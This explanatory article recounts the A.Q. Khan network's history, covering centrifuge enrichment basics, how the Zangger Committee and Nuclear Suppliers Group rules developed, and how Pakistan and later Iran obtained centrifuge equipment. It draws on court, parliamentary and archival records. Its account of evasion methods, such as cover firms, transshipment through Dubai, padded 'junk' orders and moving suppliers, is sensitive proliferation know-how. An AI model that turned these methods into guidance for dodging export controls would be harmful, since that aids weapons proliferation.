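# The A.Q. Khan network: covert nuclear procurement under export controls, and its lessons for AI hardware

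## What does a state need to enrich uranium, and what did export controls restrict?

The A.Q. Khan network was an international group of engineers, traders and workshop owners that bought, and later sold, equipment for making the explosive material in nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, built it in the 1970s to supply Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, while the main industrial states were trying to stop that technology from spreading. From 1987 the network also took on foreign customers, first Iran and later North Korea and Libya. It collapsed after the United States and its allies seized a cargo of parts bound for Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed the following year.

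Albright and Hinderstein (2005) argue in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the network adapted to the export controls of its day and even benefited from them. Whether that is right depends on what goes into an enrichment plant and which of those things a seller needed permission to export.

### How a centrifuge plant works

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, a substance whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it is the most difficult step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. Fuel for power reactors is around 3.5 percent uranium-235.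 Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons usually use about 90 percent.

The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder at high speed, which presses the heavier molecules slightly harder against the wall than the lighter ones. A vertical circulation inside the cylinder carries the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom, and separate pipes draw off each.

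The most demanding part of a centrifuge is the rotor, the tube that spins. Output grows with the rotor's length and, in practice, with roughly the square of its speed, so a rotor spinning 20 percent faster produces about 44 percent more. The strength of the rotor material relative to its weight limits that speed. Pakistan's second centrifuge type, the P-2, enriches more uranium per machine than its first, the P-1, because its rotor is made of a special high-strength steel instead of aluminium and spins faster.

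Even a good centrifuge separates only a little at a time. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in the enriched stream as in the waste stream. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the gas through porous barriers and separates far less, with a factor of at most 1.004. Because each centrifuge separates so little, engineers pipe many together in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment step by step and in parallel to raise the quantity. Wood and colleagues estimate that reaching weapons grade takes 30 to 40 steps with an early type of centrifuge.

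Centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, and a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 3.5 percent used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove 800 of the other atoms, which leaves the 7 among 200. To go from there to the 90 percent used in bombs, it has to remove only about 192 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the conclusion still holds. A plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Governments were not going to ban a technology with so much ordinary commercial use, so the controls they wrote mostly set conditions on sales.

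### Machines and parts per bomb

Albright and Hinderstein write that Iran's first large purchase from the network included 500 P-1 centrifuges, which could produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year, and that Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, enough for roughly ten bombs a year. At those rates, one bomb a year takes about 2,000 P-1 or 1,000 P-2 centrifuges.

These are round numbers that depend on unstated assumptions about the bomb and how well the plant runs. Wood and colleagues separately calculated that a plant of 5,904 P-1 machines fed with natural uranium could make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year with its pipework left as it was for reactor fuel, or more than 90 kilograms if the operators rearranged part of it. At 2,000 machines per bomb, such a plant would make about three bombs a year. Each bomb could then contain about 13 kilograms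 at the lower output or at least 30 at the higher, so the figure of 2,000 assumes either pipework suited to making weapons-grade uranium or a bomb that needs little of it.

Each centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year therefore takes something like 100,000 to 200,000 parts, not counting pipework, electrical supply or spares. A state that cannot buy a complete plant has to buy all of this, or the tools and materials to make it. So many purchases give foreign governments many chances to notice.

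### Why the plant itself is hard to find

Gaseous diffusion plants were hard to hide and even harder to afford. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recalls the post-war assumption that only the richest industrial countries could build them, so the main worry was plutonium. Newer techniques, including the centrifuge, brought enrichment within reach of smaller and poorer states.

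Centrifuge plants are also much harder to detect than gaseous diffusion plants. According to Wood and colleagues, a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, the same as an average food services facility. A gaseous diffusion plant, with its hundreds or thousands of large compressors, uses 10,000. Because a centrifuge plant uses so little power, it gives off too little heat for infrared imaging to pick out, and from outside the building can look like any other factory. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak tends to draw air in and release little uranium gas. Instruments can detect those traces, but only within a few kilometres, so they mainly help inspectors who already know where to look.

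Knowledge of the technology also spread easily. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first separated isotopes by centrifuge in 1934, but his machines lacked reliable high-speed bearings and did not succeed during the Second World War. A Soviet programme solved the bearing problem with the help of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war. Zippe was released in 1956 and took the knowledge to the West in his head. American intelligence officers found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work in Virginia. That work contributed to the centrifuges of the United States and of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Pakistan later copied Urenco's early designs, using drawings that Khan had copied and taken there.

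If an enrichment plant and the knowledge to build it are both hard to monitor, purchases are the best remaining sign of a program. In the 1970s, British officials detected an attempt to buy electrical equipment and worked out from it that Pakistan was building centrifuges. A government could stop such a purchase only if it had the legal power to do so.

### The treaty and the first list

The legal starting point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection, in return for help with civil nuclear energy and the eventual disarmament of the states that had them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections through a system of material accounts and site visits called safeguards. Safeguards are meant to detect misuse early enough for other governments to react, but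 they cannot physically prevent it. For most of the Khan period, they applied mainly to sites that states had declared.

Article III.2 of the treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. They drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026). A buyer outside the treaty had to accept IAEA safeguards, promise not to use the item for explosives, and pass on the safeguards requirement with any re-export.

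The Zangger Committee's decisions were not legally binding, and each member carried them out through its own export laws. According to the committee, it added detailed entries on centrifuge enrichment to its list only in February 1984, years after Pakistan had started purchasing.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful, using technology from Canada and the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and the reactor was not under safeguards. The test showed that civil assistance could lead to a bomb. It also exposed the limits of a committee tied to the treaty, since India, Pakistan, France and West Germany were still hesitating to ratify it. The United States therefore called a new meeting, and seven states gathered in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain,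 France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) draws on British archives to show that the Nuclear Suppliers Group developed less smoothly than its official history suggests. The members quickly agreed on their own trigger list, but not on the condition that several of them wanted most, which was that a buyer must open all of its nuclear sites to inspection and not just the one using the imported goods. France refused. The Carter administration, which took office in 1977, cared most about reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and pursued that issue elsewhere. The full group met in September 1977, decided to publish what it had agreed on, and did not meet again until March 1991.

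The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) names little of the equipment used in a centrifuge programme like Pakistan's. Its list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes, and the explanatory note gives as its one centrifuge example whole centrifuge assemblies that resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride. The note does not mention rotor metal, electrical supplies or machine tools. A government could perhaps have argued that the general phrase covered a purpose-made component, but hardly that it covered an ordinary industrial product. The guidelines called for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment plants outright. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added letters saying that they did not yet have the laws to fully apply the rules on technology, meaning designs and technical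 data.

The group knew it was leaving out ordinary industrial goods that also had weapons uses. Members called these grey-area items, and they are now known as dual-use items. One example is the inverter, which changes the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and many other machines with electric motors contain inverters, and certain high-frequency models suit centrifuges. A British official quoted by Stewart said that treating every such sale as suspect would punish a country's own exporters, while accepting every reasonable-sounding explanation would let some goods be diverted. The group discussed the matter in the 1970s but reached no agreement.

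Because the group was no longer meeting, Britain lobbied other governments one at a time, and in 1981 it proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee instead. The committee's mandate covered only specially designed nuclear goods, so the outcome was limited. Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the place to coordinate dual-use controls. His documents give this some support, because French officials told the British that they saw no need for another meeting but would not block one if the others generally wanted it.

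### The dual-use list of 1992

The politics of export controls changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when it became clear that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of itself, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication of 28 August 2003 received from the Government* (2003), much of Iraq's effort went into buying dual-use items that the group's guidelines did not cover and using them to build items that the guidelines did cover. A buyer willing to do the manufacturing could therefore get around the trigger list.

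At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the group adopted a second set of guidelines with a list of dual-use equipment and materials. Members also agreed to tell one another whenever they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult the refusing state before approving the same transfer themselves, so that a buyer could not just try the next country. With France now joining the treaty, they finally made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear sites a condition for trigger-list exports to states without nuclear weapons. In 1995 a revised IAEA circular added that suppliers should not let anyone get around the trigger list by shipping components.

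Export controls work through licences. If a European firm receives an order for a high-frequency inverter and the model is on the national control list, the firm must apply to its own government for an export licence. Officials look at the product, the buyer and the stated purpose, and may ask for an end-user certificate, a statement signed by the buyer of who will use the good and for what. They then grant or refuse the licence. If the model is not listed, the firm can normally ship it without a licence, but a country with a catch-all control can stop an unlisted export if it may serve a weapons programme. Some countries, including the United States, had such a control early, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group made it a common standard only in 2004.

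Each step has a weakness. The dual-use list is deliberately narrow. The group's current self-description, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), calls it a definitive list, worded to cover only what is "significant" and "controllable". Exporters need that precision, but a product that performs slightly below the listed level can be exported freely. An end-user certificate is useful only if somebody is willing to check it. After the goods leave, they may pass through an intermediate port where a trader can change their papers or packaging (transshipment), and then reach a buyer who is not allowed to have them (diversion). While the goods are in transit, the only remedy left is to stop and seize the shipment (interdiction).

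Members also told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, as Albright and Hinderstein point out, and the IAEA was not routinely told even about the refusals. If a programme spread its orders over a dozen countries and most of them approved, there was no shared record showing everything it had bought.

### Members and outsiders

The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own laws and decides on its own licences, and the group never rules on applications. According to the IAEA circular of 2003, few treaty members had ever been refused an export, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Trusting treaty members more is sensible if membership is a good sign of honest intentions. Iraq had already shown that it was not always a good sign, and under the guidelines, suppliers had been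 expected since 1994 to consider more than membership, but Iran and Libya were treaty members too.

The same circular, dated a few weeks before the seizure of the Libyan cargo, lists forty participating governments. It does not include China, which joined in May 2004. It also omits Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, whose port of Dubai was the network's main transshipment point. The group looked for members that could supply the listed goods, and people did not generally think of Malaysia as a nuclear supplier. But Malaysian factories could make centrifuge components, and Albright and Hinderstein argue that governments and companies in such countries were poorly prepared for the network's lucrative offers.

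Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not stop workshops in South Africa and Turkey from making centrifuge equipment for the network. South Africa had joined in 1995 and Turkey in 2000, and the South African government copied the group's dual-use list of March 2000 "in its entirety" into its own schedule of controlled goods. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that neither state enforced its laws adequately. Membership also made buying easier, because companies in these partner countries could obtain goods from other members with essentially no check on how they intended to use them.

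## How did Pakistan buy a centrifuge programme despite the controls?

Pakistan's centrifuge programme relied on designs that Khan brought home from the Netherlands. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and Urenco subcontractor. Slijper (2007) writes in *Project Butter Factory* that Khan translated technical documents during this time on the German G-2 centrifuge, which Pakistan later copied as the P-2. Slijper works for a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, but much of his evidence comes from court records and once-secret government papers.

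Security at Urenco's plant in Almelo was lax. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, the centrifuge building had a snack shop, workers without full clearance regularly passed through, and nobody thought it odd to see Khan there with a notebook.

While still in Europe, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and got the job of collecting useful centrifuge plans, according to *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012). He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had started its own enrichment work in 1974, but Khan found it hard to work under anyone, including its chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation). On 31 July 1976 the government set up a separate laboratory for him at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi, which it renamed Khan Research Laboratories in 1981.

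Dutch officials knew that Khan had taken far more advanced technology than parliament had been told about. The evidence is a secret official report of 1979 obtained by the radio programme Argos, whose announcement appears on Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch documentation site on nuclear energy. In the public version of February 1980, the government said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data. It conceded only that Pakistan had plausibly obtained sensitive knowledge through him and gained "considerable" time. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the public version left out the highly secret 4-M centrifuge, although officials had recorded in July 1979 that Khan had got hold of parts of that design.

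Khan also knew who Urenco's suppliers were, which was probably as useful to him as the drawings, because those firms already knew how to make what he wanted. By the late 1970s, British, West German and Dutch intelligence agencies had confirmed that he was approaching the firms Urenco used for equipment and engineering work. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported this in a 2005 article, which *KRL Junk Orders* (Lewis, 2005) summarises and quotes.

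### Inverters, 1975 to 1980

The best-documented purchase is of inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, a firm in Swindon, England. British, American and Indian records cover it from the first enquiry onwards.

Pakistan approached Emerson about inverters in 1975, before Khan had left the Netherlands. Dutch officials noted the approach that October, on the fringes of a Urenco security meeting, but neither they nor their German colleagues proposed doing anything about it. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online archive's summary of a letter in the British files, gives three reasons: the model was unclassified, so the enquiry was no sign of a leak; inverters had many non-nuclear uses; and nobody yet regarded Pakistan as a sensitive country.

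In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan wanted inverters, which the buyers said were for the Rawalpindi Ordnance Factory. The officials already had reasons to suspect a centrifuge plant, but they found no legal means to stop the sale and took no action. They explained this to the Americans in a note in March 1978, after Emerson had received a second Pakistani enquiry. Locke (1978) forwarded the note within the State Department in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. He had told the British that inverters might fall within the spirit, if not the letter, of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, and that Washington had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges.

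The first order apparently went through TEAM, a German company. India's foreign minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament in November 1978 that TEAM had bought a consignment from Emerson for Pakistan earlier that year, and that synthetic fibre factories used the same equipment. One member took him to mean that Pakistan had bought the inverters in the name of its textile industry, according to the transcript, the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Electrical Control Equipment to Pakistan by a British Firm* (1978). That doesn't match the ordnance factory in the British note. The buyers may have given different explanations at different times, but the records don't show whether they did.

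Emerson had broken no law. When the MP Frank Allaun asked about TEAM's purchase in July 1978, the minister Tony Benn replied that Britain had not controlled equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants at the time of the purchase, but now did (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1978). The new rule matched the trigger list, so it still did not cover ordinary inverters.

The second order, for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, came through a firm called Weargate Engineering, and Emerson refused to drop it. British officials disagreed about whether a ban was worth the trouble. One objection, in a letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), was that several countries made inverters, so a refusal might only delay Pakistan, and that licensing inverters would mean many decisions about other customers. Pakistan also already had similar inverters from the earlier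 contract, and engineers trained to use and repair them. According to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), it probably knew enough to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make copies.

According to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), ministers still decided to require a licence and to refuse it, and their officials advised telling Pakistan only that this was a general control on such equipment. The requirement, which covered inverters within a set frequency range, took effect on 9 November 1978, according to Hansard (1979).

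It is less clear how much Emerson had delivered by then. Another shipment left the port of Tilbury in August 1978, a month after Allaun's question. The government described it as a common industrial power supply unrelated to the Weargate contract. A year later Allaun said that the shipment had turned out to be relevant to the weapons programme, and that a third of the total order had reached Pakistan. The minister then in office did not dispute this, but said he could not account for a decision of the previous government (Hansard, 1979).

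Officials knew that a British ban alone would send the order to another country. They drew up a list of alternative suppliers, partly to protect Emerson from losing the order to a foreign competitor. In November 1978 Britain and the United States began sending demarches (formal diplomatic requests) to other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The National Security Archive (2011), which published the American telegrams, describes a mixed response. A West German diplomat was confident that his country had "more than adequate controls over exports", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. Swedish officials worried about controlling goods that were not on the trigger list. In December the CIA warned that Pakistan might still get the main components it lacked.

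Over the next year Britain extended its control to the parts and sub-assemblies of inverters, and West Germany tightened its own rules after repeated American approaches. Pakistan kept trying to place orders, and in 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about a possible new one before accepting it, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The company had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to fill the new order, but it knew how bad the sale would look if it became public.

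### Rotor tubes, 1976 to 1981

While the British worried about inverters, the Dutch firm Van Doorne Transmissie of Tilburg was supplying Pakistan with tubes for the rotors. It exported 6,200 high-strength steel tubes between 2 November 1976 and 10 September 1979. According to Slijper, this was probably the largest publicly known Dutch export of centrifuge material to Pakistan. The exports ended when customs officers at Schiphol airport held a batch of 300 tubes.

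The firm's manager told the press that it had worked "very openly" until then and had only just noticed that it needed a licence. He said these were "very common tubes" that anybody could order anywhere, according to an American embassy cable published by the National Security Archive. But Slijper quotes the case records to show that Van Doorne's management was convinced the tubes were for centrifuges, and adds that the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had known of the deal from the start.

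Despite both facts, a Dutch court acquitted Van Doorne in 1984 because prosecutors could not prove that anyone had developed the tubes specifically for centrifuges. How Pakistan might use them was irrelevant. Emerson's inverters had got through much the same gap in the law.

Pakistan split the work on some parts between countries. In or before April 1977, Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied with Khan in Delft, asked his former employer to do further work on a metal tube, which he said was for centrifuges. The employer declined and told the authorities, but the Dutch security service chose not to investigate. In February 1979, two employees of Urenco's Dutch partner visited Calorstat, a French subcontractor, and happened to see tubes from the Netherlands waiting for the same work. Slijper thinks the tubes came from Van Doorne.

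American officials knew about Calorstat that same month. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) lists warnings to Paris, beginning on 7 February 1979, that enabled the French government to stop 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge "bellows" Calorstat was due to ship. These bellows were probably the same parts.

As the Dutch and French routes closed, rotors turned up in Switzerland. Williamson reports that the Swiss seized about 500 of them on their way to Pakistan through Frankfurt, the first instalment of an order for some 6,500. The Americans had complained to the Swiss before. In a message published by the National Security Archive, they wrote that they had reason to believe a Swiss company had already supplied 500 rotors in the spring of 1980, and that a firm called CORA had been sending experts to Pakistan's enrichment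 programme. The dates suggest that Pakistan moved its orders as each country tightened its controls, though none of these records contains a Pakistani decision to do so.

### Middlemen, machine tools and padded orders

Until April 1979, Pakistan's purchasing office, the Special Works Organisation, could often buy directly from Dutch firms. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs then largely cut off this legal route, after the Khan affair became public. Slijper infers that middlemen such as Slebos became more important as a result. Slebos had been supplying Khan since about 1977, and his dealings in the 1980s, which Slijper reconstructs from court files, ministry papers and press reports, show roughly how the new methods worked.

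| Date | Goods | Route or stated buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Philips equipment worth 800,000 guilders | OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letterbox company that Slebos had set up, then PAK Chemical in Islamabad | Sale completed; no action against Philips |
| 1982 | Several hundred kilograms of depleted uranium (what is left after enrichment) | Belgian producer, Dutch trader, then Dubai | Authorities stopped the cargo; only the trader stood trial |
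| 1983 | American-made oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals | A firm in Sharjah; related parts went separately to a company in Rawalpindi | Customs caught it at Schiphol; Slebos stood trial |
| 1983 | Three special machines from the Swiss firm Schaublin | Polish ship from Hamburg to Karachi, for a cover firm in Islamabad | Left Hamburg |
| Mid-1980s | Japanese lathe | Punjab Fertilizer Company | Dutch government refused a licence |

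Lathes and similar machines mattered because a laboratory could use them to make its own parts. One machine could replace many later orders for components, and its civilian purpose was more believable than a rotor tube's. The refusal of the lathe also did little good. Slebos's lawyer told the court that Punjab Fertilizer bought two identical machines directly from Japan months later without any trouble.

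Dutch officials had more success when they didn't rely on the control lists. Investigators told companies not to do business with Slebos. One Philips department stopped supplying him and another insisted on government approval, while other firms cancelled his orders even for goods that needed no licence. His lawyer complained that this amounted to a ban on practising his profession. Changing the formal rules was slower. In 1986, after Slebos had tried to export 10,000 small steel balls of a kind used in centrifuges, the ministry proposed requiring a licence to export them, but the next revision of the list left them out for unknown reasons.

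Pakistan also got goods past customs officers by hiding them among others it did not need. Hibbs reported that after the late 1970s, as supplier governments began to identify its purchasing channels, Khan's organisation turned more and more to "ordering large amounts of junk", in the words of one government analyst. It first ordered a few sensitive items mixed with similar ones. Once those shipments had gone through and customs officers trusted the buyer, it ordered only what it needed. Khan asked some German and Dutch firms for tubes of the length he wanted along with slightly longer and shorter ones, for which Western officials could find no use in his programme. Hibbs relied on intelligence documents and unnamed officials, so this evidence is weaker than the court and parliamentary records, but the tube orders are specific enough to be convincing.

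### Why European firms sold

Money was the main reason Pakistan could buy the equipment despite the controls. Slebos admitted in court that he went on supplying Pakistan after an official warning in 1980, although he knew the goods might be for enrichment, because he was short of money and thought the worst he risked was a fine. In July 1985 a court sentenced him to a year in prison for supplying an oscilloscope. A year later the appeal judges reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. They took into account that he had no previous prosecutions and that prosecutors had not proved the oscilloscope was for the nuclear programme. His Swiss company, OPAK, had made a profit of 450,000 guilders in 1981 alone, more than twenty times the fine.

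Most sellers did not need to take even that risk. Slebos later said he supplied "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in". Firms could also point to official tolerance. FDO, Khan's old employer, won Pakistani orders worth 1.3 million guilders in 1979 for vacuum and measuring equipment. Its sales manager, who had travelled to Pakistan three times, said he went with the Dutch security service's permission and consulted it before and after each trip. FDO escaped conviction in 1984.

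The prosecution of Khan himself also failed. In November 1983 Dutch judges sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret centrifuge data. The appeal court overturned the verdict because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and in 1986 prosecutors decided not to prosecute him again.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), reporting on the network's later Libyan business, concluded that some of the European suppliers who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s probably knew what their parts were for, while others did not, because the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. Such ignorance is believable for a supplier of valves or pumps, but harder to believe of a firm like Van Doorne, whose managers had correctly worked out the purpose themselves.

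### What Pakistan could make, and what the controls changed

The American government wanted Pakistan to make more of its own equipment. Williamson, whose agency initiated nearly all of the roughly 300 American demarches between 1978 and 1981, explains that Pakistan was short of engineers and skilled technicians. If those few people had to make parts that Pakistan would rather have bought, they would have less time for everything else. The risk was that they would eventually learn to make the parts Pakistan needed.

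Most accounts date Kahuta's first highly enriched uranium to 1985, nine years after the laboratory opened, though some put it a few years earlier. Pakistan later ran large numbers of both P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, and by the mid-1990s it had retired enough P-1s to have some to sell. Albright and Hinderstein note that Khan was publishing articles on centrifuge technology in technical journals in the late 1980s.

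But Pakistan never stopped importing. In 1996 the Clinton administration complained about the sale of Chinese magnets for Kahuta's centrifuge bearings, and Slebos was still shipping goods to Pakistan around the time of its 1998 nuclear tests. The public record doesn't show which centrifuge parts Pakistan could make unaided in any given year. Pakistan clearly knew the whole machine well enough to build and run it, but still preferred to buy some parts and materials abroad.

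The controls made this slower and more expensive. Williamson estimated that by August 1981 they had delayed enrichment by about two years. He gives no calculation, and his agency was judging its own work, but he does acknowledge failures, such as the plant that makes uranium hexafluoride, which had met no serious obstacle. He also writes that using cover organisations in Pakistan, Europe, Canada and the Middle East had substantially raised the cost of critical components. If most of OPAK's 1981 profit came from the Philips equipment, Pakistan paid about 50% more for it through this middleman than Philips charged.

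The controls had a much greater effect on Pakistan's plutonium programme than on its centrifuge programme. France had been building Pakistan a reprocessing plant at Chashma but pulled out in 1978, partly at American urging. Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone, but according to one account that the National Security Archive cites, it remained an "empty shell" for decades. A single refusal was enough to cripple Chashma because it depended on one supplier government, whereas the centrifuge programme relied on hundreds of separate purchases, most of which Pakistan could try again elsewhere.

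None of this changed Pakistan's decision to build a bomb. The objectives on Williamson's list for the American demarches were all to make the work harder or slower. Bhutto had started the programme before anyone approached Emerson, and General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew him in 1977, kept both Khan's laboratory and the rival atomic energy commission at work. When the Americans delivered their first demarche in Brussels in November 1978, the Belgian diplomat Raoul Schoumaker said Pakistan was unlikely to give up voluntarily what Bhutto had started. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998.

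## How did the buyers become sellers, and what did Iran and North Korea receive?

By the time Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998, the network that had bought the country's centrifuge equipment abroad had been selling centrifuge technology to other countries for more than ten years.

The usual explanation for the exports is that Khan's laboratory had P-1 centrifuges and parts left over as it moved to the P-2. His foreign middlemen also wanted new orders, which Albright and Hinderstein count among the reasons for the turn to exports. The organisation hardly had to change. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, got to know Khan in the mid-1980s by selling air conditioners to the laboratory at Kahuta, according to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police. About ten years later he was shipping centrifuges for Khan.

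Surplus centrifuges explain the sales of the mid-1990s better than they explain the first sale, in 1987. Kahuta had been making highly enriched uranium for only about two years by then, and Iran bought mostly drawings, which Khan could copy without taking machines from Pakistan's own programme.

Accounts of Khan's motives depend partly on who gives them. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network collapsed, writes in his memoir that Khan offered the technology to whoever would pay from 1987 and had "a huge ego". Musharraf had an interest in this version because it explains the sales without implicating the army. Albright and Hinderstein agree that money was a motive, but add pan-Islamism (solidarity among Muslim countries) and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology.

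Muslim solidarity could explain Khan's dealings with Iran, Iraq and Libya, but not with North Korea. Hostility to export controls could explain all four, and Khan had expressed it openly in his technical articles of the late 1980s, which Albright and Hinderstein think may also have served as advertising. But hostility alone doesn't explain why his network charged for the designs, at least in Iran and Libya.

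### Iran's first purchase, 1987

Iran says it went to the black market because it could not buy openly. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iranian officials say that foreign nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion went unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution. They say that in the mid-1980s they tried and failed to finish a power reactor at Bushehr with European and Argentine firms, and to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. If this is right, the refusals helped to create the covert trade. However, this is also the explanation that reflects best on Iran, and in 2007 the IAEA said it could not yet determine the original purpose of parts of the programme.

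On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology, adding that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March.

In 2005, Iran showed inspectors a single handwritten page setting out the network's offer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists the items offered: a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, workshop equipment, and equipment for converting uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it. Two thousand P-1 centrifuges is about the number needed for one bomb a year. Iran says it took only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges from the network, and bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers.

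The drawings, valuable in themselves, covered the P-1's components and assembly, and one showed a hall with six cascades of 168 centrifuges each. Iran also received 15 pages with them on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. Iran maintains that the network included these pages without being asked.

Tahir dates Iran's contact with the network earlier than Iran does. He told the Malaysian police that Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, took part in talks between Khan and Iran in about 1984 or 1985, whereas Iran's list of its meetings with the network begins in 1986. Tahir was not involved at the time, and Mebus had died before the police issued their report. Musharraf claims that in late 2003 Pakistani intelligence intercepted a letter in which Khan advised friends in Iran to name dead people to investigators. There is no evidence that Tahir was following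 the same advice, but Musharraf's claim is a reason to be cautious about any account that gives a dead man a major role.

Iran also says that it put only three researchers on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993 and had no contact with the network in those years. An American ambassador doubted that the deal had been so limited, citing press reports that the 1987 offer was meant as the first of many "phases" of cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. By 2007 the IAEA had interviewed members of the network and checked purchasing records, and it found Iran's account of the 1987 purchase consistent with its other information. It said only that Iran's statements about the years from then until 1993 were "not inconsistent" with its findings.

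### Two containers through Dubai

The larger sale came in the mid-1990s. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir moved them through Dubai on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. An Iranian paid about $3 million in United Arab Emirates dirhams, which arrived in two briefcases and went into the apartment where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

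Iran acknowledges two shipments and says it was offered 500 sets of P-1 centrifuge components, with designs. If Tahir's two containers held all 500 sets, Iran paid about $6,000 per set. The IAEA's findings support the claim that the delivery took place, but the price comes from Tahir.

The accounts disagree on several other points:

- **Who started it.** Iran says the network approached an Iranian company in 1993 on its own initiative. Members of the network gave the IAEA a different version, and by 2007 the agency had not been able to confirm Iran's. Iran's claim is plausible, since Khan had offered his services to Iraq in 1990.
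- **What the goods were.** Tahir spoke of used centrifuges and Iran of components. Albright and Hinderstein write that the 500 machines were either retired from Pakistan's programme or made under contract for the network.
- **Whose goods they were.** The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items, which the network then delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996. Tahir remembered Libya first contacting Khan in 1997. He may simply not have known about earlier dealings.

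Physical evidence did not settle whether the machines were second-hand. Inspectors had found enriched uranium particles in Iran, some highly enriched, and contaminated parts from Pakistan were an obvious possible source. In 2005 the IAEA reported on samples from the location abroad where Iran said the network had stored the parts before shipping them. The samples contained no trace of nuclear material, but inspectors took them about ten years after the parts had left.

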